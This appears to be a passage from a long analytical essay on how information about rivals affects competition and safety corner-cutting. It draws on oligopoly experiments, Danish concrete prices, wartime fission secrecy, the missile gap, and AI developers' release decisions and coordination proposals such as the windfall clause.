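### Seeing rivals' profits

In laboratory markets, experimenters directly vary what firms know about their rivals. In a Cournot market, each firm decides how much to produce, and prices fall as total output rises. The firms earn the most if they all limit production, but each can gain by producing a little more than its share. Limiting production this way raises prices for customers, and regulators call it collusion, but for the firms it has the same structure as mutual care in a race. A more competitive market therefore corresponds to a race with more corner-cutting.

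Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2000), in *Does information about competitors' actions increase or decrease competition*, ran such markets with students at Humboldt University in Berlin. The 96 participants played in groups of four for forty rounds and knew the number of rounds from the start. In half the groups each firm chose its output, and in the other half its price. Everyone knew the costs and the demand, and had a calculator that worked out the most profitable reply to any average choice by the other three. In some groups, participants saw only their rivals' average choice after each round. In others, they also saw each rival's choice and profit.

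The table compares three theoretical outcomes with what the output-setting groups did, averaged over the last twenty rounds.

| | Output per firm | Price |
|---|---|---|
| **Theory:** all firms hold back together | 49.7 | 151.0 |
| **Theory:** equilibrium | 74.5 | 76.5 |
| **Theory:** firms copy the most profitable rival | 89.4 | 31.8 |
| **Result:** firms saw only the average | 74.7 | 76.3 |
| **Result:** firms saw each rival's output and profit | 83.4 | 52.2 |

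Firms that saw only the average settled almost exactly at the equilibrium. Firms with full information produced more and earned about a quarter less. Even the least competitive group with full information produced more than the most competitive group without it. No group in either condition came close to restricting output together.

Huck and colleagues explain this by imitation. In their market, if all four firms produce 70 units, each makes a profit of 6,160. If one raises its output to 90, its own profit falls to 6,120, but its rivals' profits fall further, to 5,227 each, because the extra output pushes down their prices. The firm that expanded now earns the most, so the others may copy it. If all three do, each of the four firms ends up with 2,520. A firm that sees only the average of its rivals' output can't copy the most profitable one, because it doesn't know which one that is.

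The individual choices fit the explanation. Among firms with full information, about half of all decisions were within 10% of the output that had earned the most in the previous round, while only about a third were within 10% of the most profitable response to what rivals had just done.

When firms set prices instead of output, extra information had a much smaller effect. The average price fell from 45.2 to 41.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Huck and colleagues suggest that imitation looks less attractive here because copying the leader means cutting one's own price, and the loss on each unit is obvious, whereas the harm from copying a rival's output comes indirectly through the market. On this account, people are most likely to copy a successful rival when they can't easily see how much they would lose by doing so.

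An earlier experiment, *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 1997), supports this. It varied what 120 participants knew about the market separately from what they knew about one another. More information about rivals' output and profits made the markets more competitive, while more information about demand and costs made them less so. In one condition, participants saw how well each rival had done but knew nothing about how the market worked, and they made losses in almost every round.

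These experiments count against the simple view that openness among competitors produces restraint. But in a repeated game, restraint depends on firms punishing anyone who abandons it, and Huck and colleagues couldn't test whether firms would do so because no group ever established restraint. Forty rounds may also be too few for inexperienced players to learn that copying the leader harms everyone.

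### Published prices in Danish concrete

In one industry, seeing each other's prices seems to have helped firms compete less. The Danish Competition Council tried to make certain markets more transparent by publishing the prices that individual firms had actually charged customers. It did this for ready-mixed concrete in October 1993, and prices then rose by 15–20%, according to Huck and colleagues, who cite a 1997 study by Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard.

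The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that the greatest obstacle to collusion is the secret price cut. A concrete plant that secretly undercuts its rivals gains only until they find out and respond, as does a cheater in the models that play out over time.

When prices are published, a rival can see a plant's price cut in the next list. Otherwise, it may know only that it has lost some orders, which could happen for many reasons. A plant that expects rivals to see a cut has little reason to lower its price, so the plants can keep prices high without making an agreement.

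However, the timing of a price rise doesn't establish its cause. Cement prices or wages might have risen, or a building boom might have let every plant charge more. Publication might also have raised prices without anyone fearing retaliation. A plant that had been giving larger discounts than its competitors would learn from the list that it could charge more. A plant that had given one builder a special price might stop once every other builder could see it and ask for the same.

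If costs or demand caused the increase, prices should also have risen in similar areas where the Council published nothing. If plants had simply learned what others charged, the lowest prices should have risen towards the rest. If plants feared retaliation, then whenever one cut its price, the others should have cut theirs soon after the next list appeared. The overall rise of 15–20% is consistent with all of these explanations, so the Danish case is only suggestive evidence for mutual restraint.

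Regulators have disagreed about such publication. Huck and colleagues describe how the European Commission allowed the release of industry totals but objected to figures that identified individual firms, because it thought they would reduce competition. American authorities judged each arrangement case by case, and Denmark later changed its policy. Someone who wanted laboratories to compete less at the expense of safety could use the Commission's reasoning to argue for publishing each laboratory's conduct.

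### Copying success and answering conduct

The students in Berlin and the concrete firms in Denmark both received detailed information about their competitors' actions but appear to have responded in opposite ways. One difference is that the students also saw their competitors' profits. Someone who sees a competitor's profit may try to match it by copying the competitor's most harmful choice. Seeing only the competitor's price or output mainly shows whether it is still holding back.

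Some evidence supports this distinction. Huck and colleagues cite an experiment by Offerman, Potters and Sonnemans in which competition was slightly less severe when firms saw one another's output but not profits. Firms with identical costs can work out each other's profits from their output, so hiding profits may help only when they are hard to infer.

The number of competitors also affects collusion. According to Huck and colleagues, collusion is common in experiments with two firms, rare with three, and almost absent with four. A firm with a single rival can respond to cheating by raising its own output, which hurts the cheat. In a group of four, the same response also hurts the two firms that had held back, and they may mistake it for more cheating. Restraint was therefore unlikely to develop in the Berlin markets, whatever the firms could see of their rivals.

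Reciprocity is much stronger between two players who can respond to each other quickly. Friedman and Oprea had pairs play a prisoner's dilemma for sixty seconds. When both players could see each other's choice and change their own at any moment, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90%. When the sixty seconds were divided into eight rounds, cooperation was less than half as common, and it nearly vanished when players chose only once. Shorter rounds let players both see and react to a change sooner, so the experiment doesn't show how much better information alone increased cooperation. It does suggest that people facing a single rival use prompt information about what that rival does to sustain restraint.

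News about a real race usually covers both what competitors do and how successful they are. If a laboratory skips a month of testing and gains a million customers, its rivals will probably hear about the customers first. They might threaten to skip their own tests unless the laboratory returns to its old standard, or they might conclude that testing is a waste of time. A report that lists only which tests each laboratory has completed would give rivals less reason to copy one that skips tests, and would still let them see whether the others were being careful.

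Success is also a misleading guide when the harm from corner-cutting is uncertain. *Humans Are More Diverse* calculates from the human data that winners of the online race had played Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. Someone who saw only the winners would learn to cut corners. Someone who also saw the setbacks might learn not to, but there would be few setbacks at low levels of risk. For example, with the maximum risk at 90%, a company that made one Unsafe move in nine would still keep its winnings nine times out of ten.

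## Cases: nuclear fission, the missile gap and AI releases

Physicists withheld results on nuclear fission from Germany, the Soviet Union hid how few long-range missiles it had, and AI developers have held back models, methods and news of their progress. Nobody can measure the effect of secrecy by rerunning these races without it, and a rival that fell behind may have done so for other reasons.

### Szilard asks for silence

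In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Germany, found that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split releases more than one new neutron, and enough of these split other nuclei, they start a chain reaction, which could drive a power station or perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about chain reactions since 1933, and in 1935 he proposed that physicists in England, America and one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, reconstructs from letters and interviews how Szilard tried again in 1939.

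Szilard started with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely and wanted to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it safer to assume that it would happen. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the main French group. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled telling him that nobody should publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. The letter as Weart describes it was more tentative. Szilard wrote that physicists might take steps to prevent publication, and that he would cable if they agreed on any. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie, mentioned that he was working on fission, and said nothing about secrecy. When no cable came, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published the news that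 fission does release neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. Szilard and his friend Edward Teller pressed Fermi to keep it quiet. Fermi thought publication was a moral duty, but he agreed to abide by the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the papers. A cable to Paris on 31 March then proposed that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to secure credit for their discoveries, but that the journals not print them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists supported the plan, and Niels Bohr, the most eminent physicist in Denmark, went along with it although he doubted that it would work.

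Joliot-Curie refused. He and his colleagues disliked secrecy, thought a bomb was many years away, and needed to be first with their results to raise money for nuclear power. They also doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of American physics. A news agency, Science Service, had made matters worse by reporting that an American group had already seen neutrons from fission and that the French had merely confirmed it. The Americans had seen only a few delayed neutrons, too few to sustain a chain reaction. The French cabled that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". The official American history of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes the refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review* that was sent in before all the Americans had joined the agreement.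 On either account, the French thought the Americans were already publishing.

This resembles the stag hunt. Joliot-Curie saw merit in mutual silence, but he stood to lose credit and money if he kept quiet while others published, and what he had heard about the others' conduct was wrong. An agreement to withhold know-how failed partly because the participants lacked reliable information about each other's conduct. But better information might not have saved it. Szilard cabled back the next day that the American group had promised to cooperate and that its result was harmless anyway, and Joliot-Curie still chose to publish.

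### What publication set off

On 22 April 1939, *Nature* published a French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The Columbia group had estimated about two, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. The true value is about 2.5, so the French estimate made a chain reaction look easier than it was.

Within weeks, German scientists wrote to the Ministry of Education and the War Office about uranium. Lit Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* reports that the Army Ordnance Office took over the research when war began in September, after receiving a number of such letters. This is good evidence that publication brought a government into the race. Weart concludes that Szilard nearly succeeded and that his failure was disastrous.

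That probably overstates what silence could have done. Germans had discovered fission, and American newspapers had been discussing chain reactions since February. The private exchange of manuscripts would also have leaked, as Fermi, Bohr and the French all expected. German troops had entered two of the scheme's four countries, Denmark and France, by June 1940, so any copies in Copenhagen or Paris would have been within their reach. Silence might have delayed the German programme, but nobody can say whether by weeks or by a year.

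Withholding the French estimate would have delayed Germany's enemies too, because the estimate also prompted the physicist George Thomson to warn the British government and start experiments with uranium. In October 1941 Thomson gave the Americans the official British report on the bomb, which helped persuade them to expand their own project. In an interview in Nuclear Museum's *World War II*, Lew Kowarski, one of Joliot-Curie's colleagues, said the French and American groups had worked before the war in "a kind of collaboration by publication". Each group used the other's results, so an agreement to withhold results would have hurt both if it worked badly.

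### The American controls of 1940

British, French and German physicists stopped publishing on fission when war began in September 1939, but the United States was neutral and its journals continued to do so. The US government did not control what they published. At a meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the American physicists censor themselves. Szilard had already begun persuading them individually to do this. The table lists the main results and what happened to them.

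| Result | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fission releases neutrons | March 1939 | The French published, then Columbia |
| Szilard's calculations for a nuclear reactor | February 1940 | Szilard withheld his own paper |
| Carbon absorbs very few neutrons | Spring 1940 | Fermi withheld it, under protest |
| Ordinary uranium can yield a new element that might fuel a bomb (later named plutonium) | May 1940 | Louis Turner withheld it at Szilard's request |
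| The first step in making that element | June 1940 | Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson published |

McMillan and Abelson had not realized that their work was related to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, which helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up a general system. Journal editors sent him any fission paper they were unsure about publishing, he circulated it among a few physicists, and he then told the editors whether to print it. The Smyth Report describes the arrangement as very successful and entirely voluntary.

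Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because the foreign laboratories that mattered most had already stopped publishing by 1940, whereas in 1939 one laboratory abroad could have defeated the scheme. Breit needed only a few American editors to cooperate. He also promised authors that their papers would eventually appear with the original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit, so they lost less by waiting. France was also collapsing, and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

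Breit's committee also solved the problem that Bostrom and colleagues describe, in which whoever is most inclined to publish the information decides for everyone who has it. McMillan and Abelson had published in good faith because nobody had told them what their result meant. Under Breit's system, authors no longer had to judge the implications of their results alone.

### Did the graphite secret mislead Germany?

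Fermi's carbon measurement is the usual example of a secret that worked. A reactor that runs on ordinary uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen. Fermi's measurement, made in the United States in the spring of 1940, favoured graphite. In January 1941 the German physicists Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made their own measurement and concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons to be suitable.

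Germany then relied on heavy water from occupied Norway and never had enough. *Piles of piles* (2020) attributes this dependence to Bothe's result and describes how Allied bombing and commando raids repeatedly disrupted the supply. *An Early History of Heavy Water* recounts that in February 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying the last shipment to Germany. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure could conceivably have changed the course of the war.

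Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) went back to the German wartime reports and dispute this account in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. Both sides let neutrons spread through a stack of graphite and measured how far they got. The absorption is 1/(3*N*²*σL*²), where *L* is that distance, *N* is the number of atoms in a given volume and *σ* measures how strongly carbon scatters neutrons. Bothe and Fermi both used a value of *σ* that was about a fifth too low, which made graphite look about a fifth more absorbent than it was. Park and colleagues redid the calculations with modern values. The table gives absorption in millibarns, a unit for how readily a nucleus captures a neutron. Its last column converts all the impurities into the amount of boron that would absorb as much.

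| Material | Absorption | Boron equivalent (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|
| German graphite (Siemens) | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| American graphite, ordinary grade | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| American graphite, from purer coke | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| American graphite, reactor grade | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | 3.2 | – |

Bothe's error was smaller than the legend suggests, and German graphite was much worse than American graphite. He mistakenly attributed neutron absorption to the carbon when it came largely from boron. To measure the impurities, he burned a sample and tested the ash, not knowing that burning drives off much of the boron. Fermi did the same experiment within two weeks of Bothe and was just as puzzled by his results.

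Reading Fermi's figure of 3.0 for pure carbon would have given Bothe good reason to suspect impurities, but he already knew that number. Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist of the German project, had predicted it in 1939, and Bothe thought he had refuted the prediction. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron in the spring of 1941 without American help. When the German Army reviewed the project in February 1942, it acknowledged the boron but still rejected graphite because it thought making purer carbon was practically impossible.

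For Germany that was close to the truth. Graphite is made from coke, and the Americans had found an exceptionally clean petroleum coke in Pennsylvania, ran their furnaces hotter, and gave the work the highest priority in the war economy. Germany's imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940, and its steel industry was short of every kind of coke. In 1980, a former student of Bothe's calculated that a reactor built with the Siemens graphite would have had to be much larger than the one Fermi completed in Chicago in December 1942, too large to be practical.

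Still, an early hint from America might have led the Germans to look for purer graphite. A Siemens manager told Heisenberg in 1947 that the company could have supplied a small amount in 1940. But the Americans planned on 250 tons for their large experiment, so a small amount would not have been nearly enough. The missing figure may have made it easier for Germany to give up on graphite, but the shortage of clean coke probably mattered more.

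### What Flerov noticed

In a well-known story, the American controls backfired in the Soviet Union. According to a 1995 review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* in *The New York Review of Books*, the physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics. He concluded, correctly, that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one.

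Flerov was right, but the missing papers were more ambiguous evidence than the story implies. According to the Smyth Report, war work soon absorbed most American physicists, and almost no papers reached the censors. Journals would have published fewer physics papers even if nobody had been working on a bomb. Soviet nuclear physics had stopped in 1941 because the physicists were needed elsewhere, not because they were secretly building a bomb.

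The letter may also have made little difference. In Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway says that a spy had sent Moscow the British report on the bomb in October 1941, six months before Flerov wrote. Moscow did nothing with it. German troops were approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected that the British had planted the information. Stalin signed an order to investigate a uranium bomb only in September 1942, after further intelligence about German work had arrived. According to an archive's summary of a letter from Kurchatov, the physicist whom Stalin put in charge, both Soviet scientists and intelligence reports prodded Stalin to act. The review of Holloway's book leaves open whether Flerov's letter alone would have been enough.

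So the controls hid know-how from journal readers, though at least one reader noticed the gap in publications and inferred that something was going on. Spies still obtained the know-how, and soon supplied far more than the journals would have printed.

### Racing against a project nobody could see

The Americans hid their fission results, and secrecy also kept them from knowing how far Germany had got. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), Szilard drafted the 1939 letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that urged the United States to begin work on a bomb. By April 1940 an American committee had heard that a large section of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin was working on uranium, but it had no way of telling how well the work was going.

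At first this fear did not produce much of a race. Einstein's letter led to a committee and a grant of $6,000. By November 1941 the government had approved about $300,000 in all, while a single radar laboratory had a budget of several million. Fear of Germany gave the Americans a reason to want the bomb, but the government expanded the program only in December 1941, after British and American scientists had separately reported that a bomb was feasible.

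Two months later the German Army concluded instead that uranium would not settle the war soon enough to matter, and it handed the research to the civilian Ministry of Education. The physicists continued working with heavy water on a modest scale. Holloway cites an estimate that the whole German project employed about 1,000 people. The Americans therefore built most of their much larger project after Germany, their supposed rival, had given up on a bomb.

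The Americans found out almost three years later, in November 1944, when their Alsos intelligence mission captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The long detection lag had the same effect on the Americans as on the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models, even though Germany had not stopped out of restraint and had no wish to reassure anyone.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think this uncertainty about Germany is part of the reason speed took priority over safety. They recount that Teller feared a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the government to delay while scientists did more calculations and tests. The calculations made such a disaster look very unlikely, although Teller and others stayed uneasy until after the first test. Uncertainty about Germany may help explain the priority given to speed in the earlier years, but it can't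 explain the test itself, which took place in July 1945, two months after Germany had surrendered.

They also quote Einstein's remark that, had he known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb". (They say he wrote this to President Roosevelt, but the remark comes from *Newsweek* in 1947, and Roosevelt had died in 1945.) The remark is strong evidence of Einstein's own motive but less informative about the project, because he did almost nothing for it beyond signing the letter, and it got its money more than two years later.

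A competitor whose rival has dropped out will keep going if it wants the prize for other reasons. If fear of Germany had been the only motive for building the bomb, the news from Strasbourg should have ended the work. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who had at first vowed silence about fission, left the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos around the end of 1944, but hardly anyone followed him. He later recalled that some colleagues wanted to find out whether the bomb would work, others hoped it would save lives by ending the war with Japan, and some worried about their careers. The government had already spent a great deal, and it also wanted the weapon for use against Japan and was thinking about the Soviet Union.

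### Two rivals, one informed and one not

Secrecy may have helped the Americans, because German leaders might have spent much more on their own project if they had known how close the Americans were to an atomic bomb. When Heisenberg, interned in England with his colleagues, heard the first radio report of Hiroshima in August 1945, he did not believe the bomb was atomic. A firm in a patent race may also hide its progress to keep rivals from spending more.

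The Soviet Union offers a rough comparison, since its leaders did know about their rivals' progress. Spies had told them that the British thought a bomb feasible, and later gave them details of the American design. Yet Holloway estimates that in early 1945 the Soviet project was no larger than the German one had been. That May, Kurchatov and Beria asked for only another 400 people. Being well informed had not made Stalin hurry, at least while he was fighting for survival and could not be sure that his spies were telling the truth.

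The bombing of Hiroshima led Stalin to turn the Soviet atomic bomb project into a crash programme two weeks later, and by 1951 it employed more than 600,000 people. He already knew that the Americans were building a bomb, but he learned from Hiroshima that it worked and what it could do to a city. No secrecy rule could have hidden this once the United States had decided to use the bomb.

After that, withholding know-how could affect only how fast the Soviet Union caught up. It tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the programme began in earnest. Holloway thinks it would have taken longer without the stolen designs, and he notes that Soviet scientists still had to check everything themselves because they couldn't fully trust the source. They later developed a hydrogen bomb with no useful intelligence. The American attempt to control materials was little more successful. General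 Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, claimed in December 1945 that 90% of the world's uranium and thorium was under friendly control, but Soviet prospectors then found large deposits in East Germany.

Holloway also considers whether telling Stalin openly about the bomb, as Bohr had wanted, would have eased the rivalry. He began his research sympathetic to the idea but became doubtful, because Stalin would have wanted his own bomb in any case. He still thinks a frank statement at the Potsdam conference in July 1945 might have made later relations somewhat less hostile. The Americans would have been telling Stalin what he already knew, and he might have taken it as a threat.

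### The missile gap

In the late 1950s the Soviet Union withheld a capability level, the number of intercontinental missiles it had ready to fire, from its own public and the rest of the world. The launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957 proved that it could build a powerful rocket, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev later claimed that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The Americans could verify that the Soviets had such a rocket, but had to guess how many missiles they were producing.

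American intelligence agencies greatly overestimated the Soviet missile force. In 1958 they judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962, and early in 1960 they forecast 140 to 200 by the middle of 1961. The first successful American spy satellite returned its film in August 1960, and the estimates fell as coverage improved. In September 1961 the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers. The true figure seems to have been four. By then the United States had dozens of intercontinental missiles, as well as missile submarines and far more bombers than the Soviet Union.

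Soviet secrecy made the United States race harder. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the missile gap, and in early 1961 he sped up the Minuteman missile and the Polaris submarine. The one-shot models predict this response when a side is far ahead but doesn't know it.

The correction ended the public alarm about Soviet superiority, and in October 1961 a senior Pentagon official announced that the United States was well ahead. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, partly because the programmes already had money, factories and supporters in Congress. Another reason was that satellites could show only what the Soviet Union had already built, not what it planned to build next, and a missile programme takes years. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if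 it had known more about Soviet plans.

The Soviet side reacted differently, because the satellites had exposed its weakness and it could no longer gain anything by bluffing. In 1962 Khrushchev put medium-range missiles in Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to make up for his shortage of long-range ones. By the end of the decade the Soviet Union had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles. It might have built them anyway, but revealing the gap did not persuade the side that was behind to give up.

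Both governments mostly responded by building more, so the episode is better evidence about the motive to race than about cutting corners on safety.

### AI: withheld models

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the best-known early case of an AI developer holding back a model. GPT-2 could continue almost any passage in fluent English, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others and send spam. In February, OpenAI described the model in a paper but released only a small version. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

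OpenAI withheld the finished GPT-2 model from everyone except a few partners, but the method was still available because GPT-2 was largely a bigger version of a published design. Headlines about a program too dangerous to release probably drew more attention to it than an ordinary release would have.

Rivals did not visibly slow down. In August 2019, three months before the full release, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the largest version. That same month, the chip maker Nvidia announced that it had trained a language model more than five times as large. OpenAI had been trying to prevent misuse and to get researchers used to thinking before they published, so the release should not be judged as a failed attempt to stop a race. But the case suggests that withholding a model gains little time when the method is public and computing power is cheap.

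### AI: withheld methods and withheld news

OpenAI did the reverse with GPT-4 in March 2023. Anyone could pay to use the model, but the technical report left out its size, the hardware and computing power used to train it, the training data and the training method. OpenAI cited both competition and safety. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each mattered, because a company that wanted only to protect its lead would have withheld the same things.

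Strong competitors to GPT-4 appeared even though OpenAI kept its design secret. Anthropic released its first Claude model in March 2023, on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4. Google announced Gemini Ultra that December and claimed that it beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. In July 2024 Meta released a model roughly as good as GPT-4 that anyone could download. Rivals therefore took between nine and sixteen months to catch up. Nobody knows how long they would have taken if OpenAI had published the design. Secrecy may have added months of trial and error, or rivals may have guessed most of what they needed or learned it from staff they hired away. It didn't discourage them from trying, because they could all see what GPT-4 could do.

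OpenAI had also withheld news of GPT-4 for about seven months after finishing its initial training in August 2022, and used the time partly for safety testing. Such a delay might reduce racing, but this one did little to calm competitors because they were reacting to ChatGPT, which ran on an older, weaker model and came out that November. The public response to ChatGPT alarmed Google's managers, who declared a "code red" and released a rival chatbot within months.

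Before launching GPT-4, OpenAI asked expert forecasters how different launch choices might speed up its rivals. They predicted that waiting a further six months and announcing the model more quietly would each reduce this effect. OpenAI did not wait the extra six months, so nobody could check the forecasts. OpenAI added that a quiet announcement has a limited effect when people can easily try a new capability. It had introduced ChatGPT as a modest research preview, and Google still responded with alarm within a month.

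## Changing the stakes and making promises binding

On 20 January 2026, the heads of two competing AI laboratories said in Davos that they would like the technology to arrive more slowly. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said a slightly slower pace might help society get the change right, but that it "would require some coordination". Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he preferred Hassabis's longer timeline to his own. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, when the moderator replied that Amodei could just slow down, he answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang's Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026) reports that he also objected to the recent easing of American limits on chip exports. He said that if China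 couldn't buy the chips, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was very confident that the two of them could work it out.

Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* reports that two AI CEOs thought it would probably be better for everyone if they slowed down. Players in a prisoner's dilemma would also all prefer that everyone take care rather than everyone cut corners, but they cut corners anyway. For the laboratories to slow down, something has to change their payoffs or make their promises binding.

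### Lower stakes compared with secrecy

The table compares the effect of halving enmity (how much a team minds a rival's safe victory) with the effect of hiding capability levels. Each figure is the risk of disaster in a two-team race, calculated from the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

| | *µ* = 1.5 | *µ* = 2 | *µ* = 3 | *µ* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full enmity, public information | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
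| Full enmity, private information | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Half enmity, public information | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Half enmity, private information | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

When *µ* is 1.5, secrecy lowers the risk from 0.52 to 0.50, while halving enmity lowers it to 0.30. When *µ* is 2, secrecy lowers it from 0.42 to 0.33, and halving enmity lowers it to 0.23. The two are about equally effective when *µ* is 3, and secrecy lowers the risk more when *µ* is 4, where ability counts for much more than recklessness. Combining them doesn't always help, and when *µ* is 1.5, teams that have already halved their enmity are slightly safer without secrecy.

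These numbers depend on the model's assumptions that the team with the highest score always wins and that each team chooses its safety level once. They also don't measure how hard either policy would be to carry out. A government can order laboratories to keep their results private, but it has no similar way to make them care half as much about losing.

### Sharing the prize

The simplest way to make losing less painful is to give the loser part of the winnings. In the original prisoner's dilemma, a laboratory that cuts corners alone gets 4 and its careful rival gets 0. If the corner-cutter had to hand over 1.5 points, it would get 2.5, less than the 3 it gets from mutual care. The careful laboratory would get 1.5, more than the 1 it gets by cutting corners too. Care becomes the dominant strategy, and any transfer above 1 has the same effect. But somebody has to establish which laboratory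 cut corners before the transfer can be made.

The windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, requires whichever firm gets rich to donate to good causes. Because wealth is hard to hide, the clause can work even when nobody can see who skipped the safety tests.

Bova and colleagues calculate that the clause multiplies enmity by (1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*), where *τ* is the share of the prize that the winner donates and *d* is how bad a firm finds the donation, from 0 (as good as winning itself) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). If *d* is 0, pledging half the prize halves enmity. If *d* is 0.5, firms have to pledge two-thirds to get the same reduction. If *d* is 1, even a very large pledge does not reduce enmity, because a losing firm gets no satisfaction from where the money goes. The clause's effect therefore depends on who chooses the causes as well as on how much the winner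 gives.

Firms can gain from the clause despite giving so much away. For example, two bitter enemies with public information and *µ* = 1.5 can each expect a payoff of 0.24 without a clause, where a safe win is worth 1. The payoff is low because each firm wins only half the time and more than half of all races end in disaster. If both pledge two-thirds of the prize and *d* is 0.5, each can expect 0.35. Pledging everything would also be better for them than having no clause, as long as each valued the donations at more than 24% of a win for itself. At *µ* = 3, where the race is already less dangerous, that threshold rises to 35%. Bova and colleagues report the same pattern, with firms more willing to sign when the competition is more dangerous.

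However, a firm that learns it is far ahead may want to withdraw. With the two-thirds pledge, the same payoffs imply that a leader does better without the clause once its lead exceeds two-thirds, which happens in about 31% of races at *µ* = 1.5. Bova and colleagues conclude that firms rarely want to withdraw after learning their positions, but that may not hold for a pledge this large. Withdrawal would do limited damage because a leader that far ahead would still choose a safety level of at least 0.67.

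The winner could also refuse to pay. Bova and colleagues cite O'Keefe and colleagues' worry that a firm with a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. The clause also does little about motives other than money. A government that fears a rival's military lead will not be much reassured if the rival's laboratory funds malaria research.

### Scientists who care less about being first

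Structural biology offers some evidence on stakes. Researchers work out the shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, and much of the credit goes to whoever finishes first. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used the archive in *Race to the Bottom: Competition and Quality in Science* (2025) because it includes objective measures of each structure's quality, such as how fine its detail is.

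Hill and Stein estimated how promising each protein was from what scientists knew about it beforehand. They compared this estimate with how many teams competed over the protein, how long a team worked between collecting its data and depositing the structure, and how good the structure was. More promising proteins attracted more competition, and teams finished their structures faster and to a lower standard.

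Hill and Stein looked separately at structural genomics groups, large programmes whose scientists have less to gain from publishing first. If the work on promising proteins was poor because those proteins are harder to get right, these groups should have done just as badly on them. The pattern was weaker among these groups, which suggests that the reward for publishing first caused much of the haste. All the groups used the same public archive, so a difference in what they could see of their rivals is a less likely explanation.

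The comparison isn't an experiment, and the programmes may have had better equipment or more standard procedures. A poor protein structure also doesn't harm anyone in the way an unsafe AI system might. Still, the comparison is evidence that working professionals are more careful when the rewards for finishing first are smaller.

### Rewards for being careful

Customers or employees could reward care, which would change the stakes without shrinking the prize for speed. If care brought a laboratory an extra 1.5 points whatever its rival did, the prisoner's dilemma would disappear. By being careful rather than rushing, the laboratory would get 4.5 points instead of 4 if its rival was careful, and 1.5 instead of 1 if its rival rushed.

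Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claims that something like this already happens. He writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies "almost without fail" take more interest in the practice. He calls this effect a race to the top.

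Amodei has an obvious stake in this account and gives no figures. He also admits that a leading company has more influence on the others but speeds up the whole field by staying ahead. The mechanism is plausible, but recruits, like customers, can reward only conduct they can see.

### Giving up the freedom to cheat

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a party can gain by restricting its own choices. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so its enemy has to believe that it will fight. Restricting one's choices can also make a promise believable. Schelling imagines a kidnapper who would like to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim would gladly promise silence, but once he is free he has no reason to keep his word. Schelling's solution is for the victim to confess a shameful secret, or to commit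 a crime in front of the kidnapper. The kidnapper can then safely let him go, because each could expose the other.

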